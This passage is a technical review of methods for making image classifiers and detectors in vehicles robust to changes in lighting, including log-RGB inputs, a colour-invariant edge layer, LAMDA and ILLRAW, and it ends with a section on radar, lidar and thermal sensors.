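| Network | Unaltered | Added light | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.0 → 99.99 | 75.8 → 79.4 | 61.4 → 73.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 96.1 → 99.99 | 73.8 → 76.1 | 56.7 → 65.9 |
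| Swin-T | 99.5 → 99.99 | 75.6 → 76.6 | 71.1 → 74.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.0 → 99.99 | 71.1 → 75.4 | 68.1 → 76.3 |

On US signs, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 13.2 points under added light and by 4.5 to 10.2 points under shadow. On unaltered US signs, the change ranged from −0.2 to +1.0 points.

The training set contained no altered images, so the shadows and lights were new to the networks. The content of the descriptions also seems to matter, since irrelevant text lowered ResNet-18's accuracy under shadow by 6.4 points, whereas the real descriptions raised it by 12.5. The two losses raised it by only 3.0 and 4.9 points when used separately. The descriptions may help by favouring features that a shadow leaves in place, such as the border and the symbol, but the trial doesn't test this.

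Several things limit how far LAMDA's figures can be trusted. It's odd that four different networks all reached 99.99%. The nine rival methods include blurring, JPEG compression and contrast adjustment, but none trains on darkened or brightened signs, so plain photometric augmentation might have done as well. The figures also pool all categories, so they don't show how often the networks confuse similar signs. Networks tend to confuse one speed limit with another under a shadow, and a loss designed to raise the scores of similarly named signs could narrow the margins between them. The only physical test used printed patches, which LAMDA's networks resisted in 12 of 16 cases and the ordinary networks in 6.

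### Changing what the network receives

An image classifier mostly works with differences between neighbouring pixels. In an ordinary image, those differences depend on the light. Taking logarithms of the colour channels removes that dependence when the light is uniform. *Logarithmic Lenses* (Maxwell, Singhania and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks benefit from these log-RGB images.

The researchers collected about 10,000 RAW photographs of ten kinds of object, including stop signs, and prepared each as an ordinary JPEG, an image with values proportional to light, and the logarithm of that image. They also randomly changed the light's colour and intensity in copies of the test photographs. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 in percent.

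| Input | Unaltered | New colour | New intensity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary JPEG | 86.9 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| Proportional to light | 88.9 | 75.7 | 76.3 | 71.9 |
| Logarithm | 90.6 | 86.9 | 87.2 | 83.9 |

The gains were smaller in DenseNet121, which already handled the altered photographs better. Using logarithms raised its accuracy under both changes from 81.0% to 86.9%.

This test strongly favours logarithms because the researchers simulated the new lights by multiplying the images' channels. A logarithm turns that multiplication into an added constant, which a network can cancel by subtracting neighbouring pixel values. Real lighting also introduces highlights, mixed light sources and metamers, which logarithms don't cancel.

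In a third network, with 11 layers, augmentation raised accuracy under both changes by about 20 points, and using logarithms instead of JPEGs added about 3 more. Without augmentation, logarithms lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 72.1% to 70.4% and raised it under both changes only from 54.7% to 56.2%. After training on altered photographs, the network scored 73.5% with JPEGs and 76.4% with logarithms under both changes.

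Logarithms are easy to adopt. Maxwell and colleagues got nearly the same results by undoing the gamma step in existing 8-bit JPEGs and then taking logarithms. However, the networks needed different training settings, and resizing an image after taking the logarithm spoils it.

Logarithms leave the light in the image, where the network may use it or cancel it. The colour-invariant layer of Lengyel and colleagues removes it before the network starts. The layer computes three weighted sums of red, green and blue at each pixel. $E$ estimates the overall brightness, and $E_\lambda$ and $E_{\lambda\lambda}$ estimate how the spectrum slopes and curves across wavelengths. The most successful version then outputs

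$$W = \frac{1}{E}\sqrt{\sum_{F}\big(F_x^2 + F_y^2\big)}, \qquad F \in \{E,\; E_\lambda,\; E_{\lambda\lambda}\}$$

where $F$ stands for each of the three sums in turn, and the subscripts $x$ and $y$ mean its rate of change across and down the picture. Doubling the light doubles both the square root and $E$, so $W$ stays the same. What remains is a map of edges, with one number per pixel. The network learns for itself how much to blur the picture first, since less blur keeps more detail but also more noise.

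In networks trained with augmentation, adding the layer raised accuracy on CODaN's night photographs from 48.3% to 59.7%, and on its day photographs from 80.4% to 81.5%. With the layer but no augmentation, night accuracy was 53.6%, so the layer alone did better than augmentation alone, and the two together did best. Training included no night photographs, which makes this the best evidence from any of these trials that changing the input can help under new, real light. A simpler change may be enough, since the contrast adjustment by Otsuka and colleagues brought a similar night-time gain on the same collection.

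Lengyel and colleagues also trained networks to label every pixel in daytime street scenes, then tested them on night scenes. The layer raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 34.1% to 41.6% on one set of 50 images, and from 30.6% to 34.5% on another of 151. Training on night images helped more than cancelling brightness did. The best of these systems reached 49.4% and 42.5%.

$W$ cancels only the strength of the light. The researchers built three other versions that cancel more:

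| Version | Shading | Highlights | Light's strength | Light's colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | no | no | yes | no |
| C | yes | no | yes | no |
| N | yes | no | yes | yes |
| H | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three did worse than $W$ at night. They miss edges between weakly coloured surfaces, such as grey road and grey kerb, and amplify noise in dark areas. (The table holds only under the layer's assumptions, which include a single uniform light and, for every version except H, matt surfaces.)

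RAW detection gives the network the RAW readings, which preserve fine differences in dark areas, without trying to cancel the illumination. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) adds a small module that estimates a map of how bright each region is. It also filters green separately from red and blue, because green readings are generally higher, so they hold more detail in dark regions but saturate sooner in bright ones. The module then combines the two sets of filtered readings according to the brightness map.

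Wang and colleagues tested ILLRAW on 7,785 real RAW photographs taken in daylight, low light, rain and fog. With one standard detector, the average precision was 18.4% on ordinary images, 18.1% on RAW images and 23.3% with ILLRAW. With another detector, the figures were 16.6%, 20.5% and 22.3%. RAW images alone therefore helped only the second detector. ILLRAW slowed the detectors slightly, from 40.8 to 38.1 and from 43.1 to 42.3 images per second. The team used the dataset's own training and test split, so the detectors had probably seen similar conditions in training.

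### Ignoring the light or representing it

The argument for ignoring the light is that the label shouldn't depend on it. A network that never receives the light's strength can't rely on it and doesn't need training examples at every strength. Zhu and colleagues, however, argue that light carries useful information and that people's perception is stable because they model it. Physics supports them in one respect, because a yellow sign under a reddish lamp and an orange sign under a white lamp can produce the same pixels, and telling them apart by colour requires some estimate of the lamp's light.

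The two positions differ less than they seem to, because invariance is a property of the label, and a network can keep its label stable while representing the light in its earlier layers. DeepCC seems to have done this, since it learned to use the room as evidence of the lamp although it was trained only to report the surface's colour. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell which sky lit the scene from the middle layers of their comparison network, which had ordinary training. The classifier's accuracy fell by nearly half in the last block of layers, so the network had apparently dropped much of that information by then.

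Comparing the gap between accuracy in ordinary and difficult light before and after each change helps show how each one affects invariance.

| Change | Difficult condition | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photometric augmentation | real night | 43.0 | 32.1 |
| Colour-invariant layer, on top of augmentation | real night | 32.1 | 21.8 |
| Logarithms, ResNet-18 | simulated colour and intensity | 19.6 | 6.7 |
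| LAMDA, ResNet-18 | simulated shadow | 34.6 | 26.1 |
| ILLRAW, first detector | real low light | 4.9 | 5.8 |

ILLRAW raised scores in every condition but did not make detection more invariant, because it helped more in ordinary light than in low light and so widened the gap for both detectors. However, in simulated darkness on another dataset, PascalRAW, it narrowed the gap from 7.4 points for a detector given plain RAW images to 4.0.

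These figures initially suggest that ignoring the light works better than estimating it. The large reductions come from methods that cancel the light or make it easy to cancel, while explicit estimates of it have added little. When Wang and colleagues removed the brightness map from ILLRAW, they lost only 0.5 of the 6.5 points the full module had gained. Most of the improvement came from treating the colour channels separately.

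But the trials used different baselines. Lengyel and colleagues compared their layer with a network trained only on daylight images, while Zhu and colleagues compared theirs with a network already trained under ten lights. The figures from Zhu and colleagues therefore measure what representing the light adds once the training data is varied, and their baseline may already have included much of the benefit of varied data. None of these trials tests both approaches on the same images.

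The versions of the colour-invariant layer that cancelled more did worse, and simple logarithms, which cancel nothing by themselves, did well. This suggests that a designer should cancel only the light's strength, which rarely decides a category, and let the network work out the light's colour from the surroundings. The large gains from $W$ and the small gains from lighting labels fit this reading, though the evidence for leaving colour to the network comes mainly from rendered rooms.

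### What the gains cost

Removing the effects of lighting can also remove information needed to tell categories apart. $W$ is zero inside both a plain red sign and a plain orange one, because nothing changes from one pixel to the next. The colours still affect the strength of the edge at the sign's border, but a network that uses this layer's output has to identify most signs by outline, symbol and text. That may work for stop signs, which are the only eight-sided signs, but it would be a bad choice for checking whether a worker's jacket is orange or grey.

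Lengyel and colleagues found that simply combining the ordinary image with the edge map as input lowered the network's performance. *Addressing Illumination-Based Domain Shifts in Deep Learning* (Lengyel, 2019), the forerunner of that work, reports that networks trained from scratch on colour invariants also learned less well than those trained on ordinary images. They caught up, and sometimes did better, when training started from a network already trained on ordinary images.

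The thesis also measures the loss directly, by testing how well pixel comparison finds a photographed object among 1,000 objects after the lamp has moved or changed colour.

| Representation | Found after the lamp moved | Found after its colour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour | 483 | 997 |
| Each channel's share of the total | 819 | 524 |
| An early form of H | 662 | 215 |
| An early form of N | 796 | 973 |

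Describing a pixel by each colour channel's share of the total cancels shading, which helps when the lamp moves. It also removes brightness, which makes different objects harder to tell apart. When the lamp changes colour, a search using the remaining information returns the wrong result nearly half the time.

Augmentation can also destroy colour information if the hue shifts are too large. The red and orange signs from the fixed-rule examples have hues of 2.3° and 23.1°. If the program shifts hues by up to 36° either way, a tenth of the colour circle, and keeps the labels, many altered orange signs will have the hue of a real red sign but still be labelled "orange". Training will then favour a network that ignores hue. The reddish lamp shifted the orange sign's hue by about 12°, so a smaller range would cover that lamp and preserve more of the difference between red and orange.

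Logarithms avoid this problem because they keep the colours. Under changes in both colour and intensity, accuracy on the five kinds of object with a typical colour was 84.3% with logarithms and 70.0% with JPEGs. For stop signs, it was 97.0% with logarithms and 87.5% with JPEGs. On unaltered stop signs, accuracy was slightly lower with logarithms (98.0% against 99.5%), a difference of three photographs out of 200.

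The $W$ layer, LAMDA and logarithms in the standard networks mostly raised accuracy in ordinary light. But four ready-made colour invariants that Lengyel and colleagues tried for comparison cut ResNet-18's daytime accuracy from 80% to between 61% and 71%, and lowered its accuracy at night as well. Training on emulated white-balance errors also somewhat lowered AlexNet's accuracy on unaltered pictures. Engineers should measure daytime accuracy after every such change, because most driving happens by day.

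The evidence is weakest for performance under unseen lights. Only the CODaN and street-scene trials tested models on real night photographs after training them on real daylight photographs alone. The logarithm and LAMDA trials simulated their lights, and the German brightness trial used photographs of the target condition. None of the trials tested sodium lamps, low sun or flickering LED signals separately.

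These trials provide even less evidence about reflectance invariance. The closest is a test by Robey and colleagues on signs whose colour had partly washed out. Their generator learned from mild colour loss, and the classifier scored 89.4% on the most severe level, compared with 78.8% for ordinary training. That is encouraging for faded signs, but real fading affects some pigments more than others and does not affect the background. None of these trials isolates the effect of wet surfaces, or of the retroreflective clothing that caused the most worrying results on the test track.

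### Adding sensors that work without visible light

A vehicle can also depend less on invariance by using sensors that visible light hardly affects. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. Lidar uses laser pulses in a similar way to map an object's shape. A thermal camera records the heat that a person or an engine gives off. All three work on an unlit road, though heavy fog weakens lidar, and a pedestrian may hardly stand out in a thermal image on a hot day.

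These sensors help most with detecting whether an object is present. None of them can distinguish a red signal from a green one, or an orange sign from a yellow one, so those labels still depend on the camera.

How many pedestrians a car misses depends heavily on how its software combines the sensors. In a hypothetical example, the camera misses 10% of pedestrians at night and the radar misses 20%, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either sensor detects someone misses 2%, while a car that brakes only when both do misses 28%, more than with the camera alone. However, braking when either sensor detects someone also means braking for false alarms from either one. In the IIHS track tests, the two cars that combined a camera with radar did far worse than the one that had only cameras.
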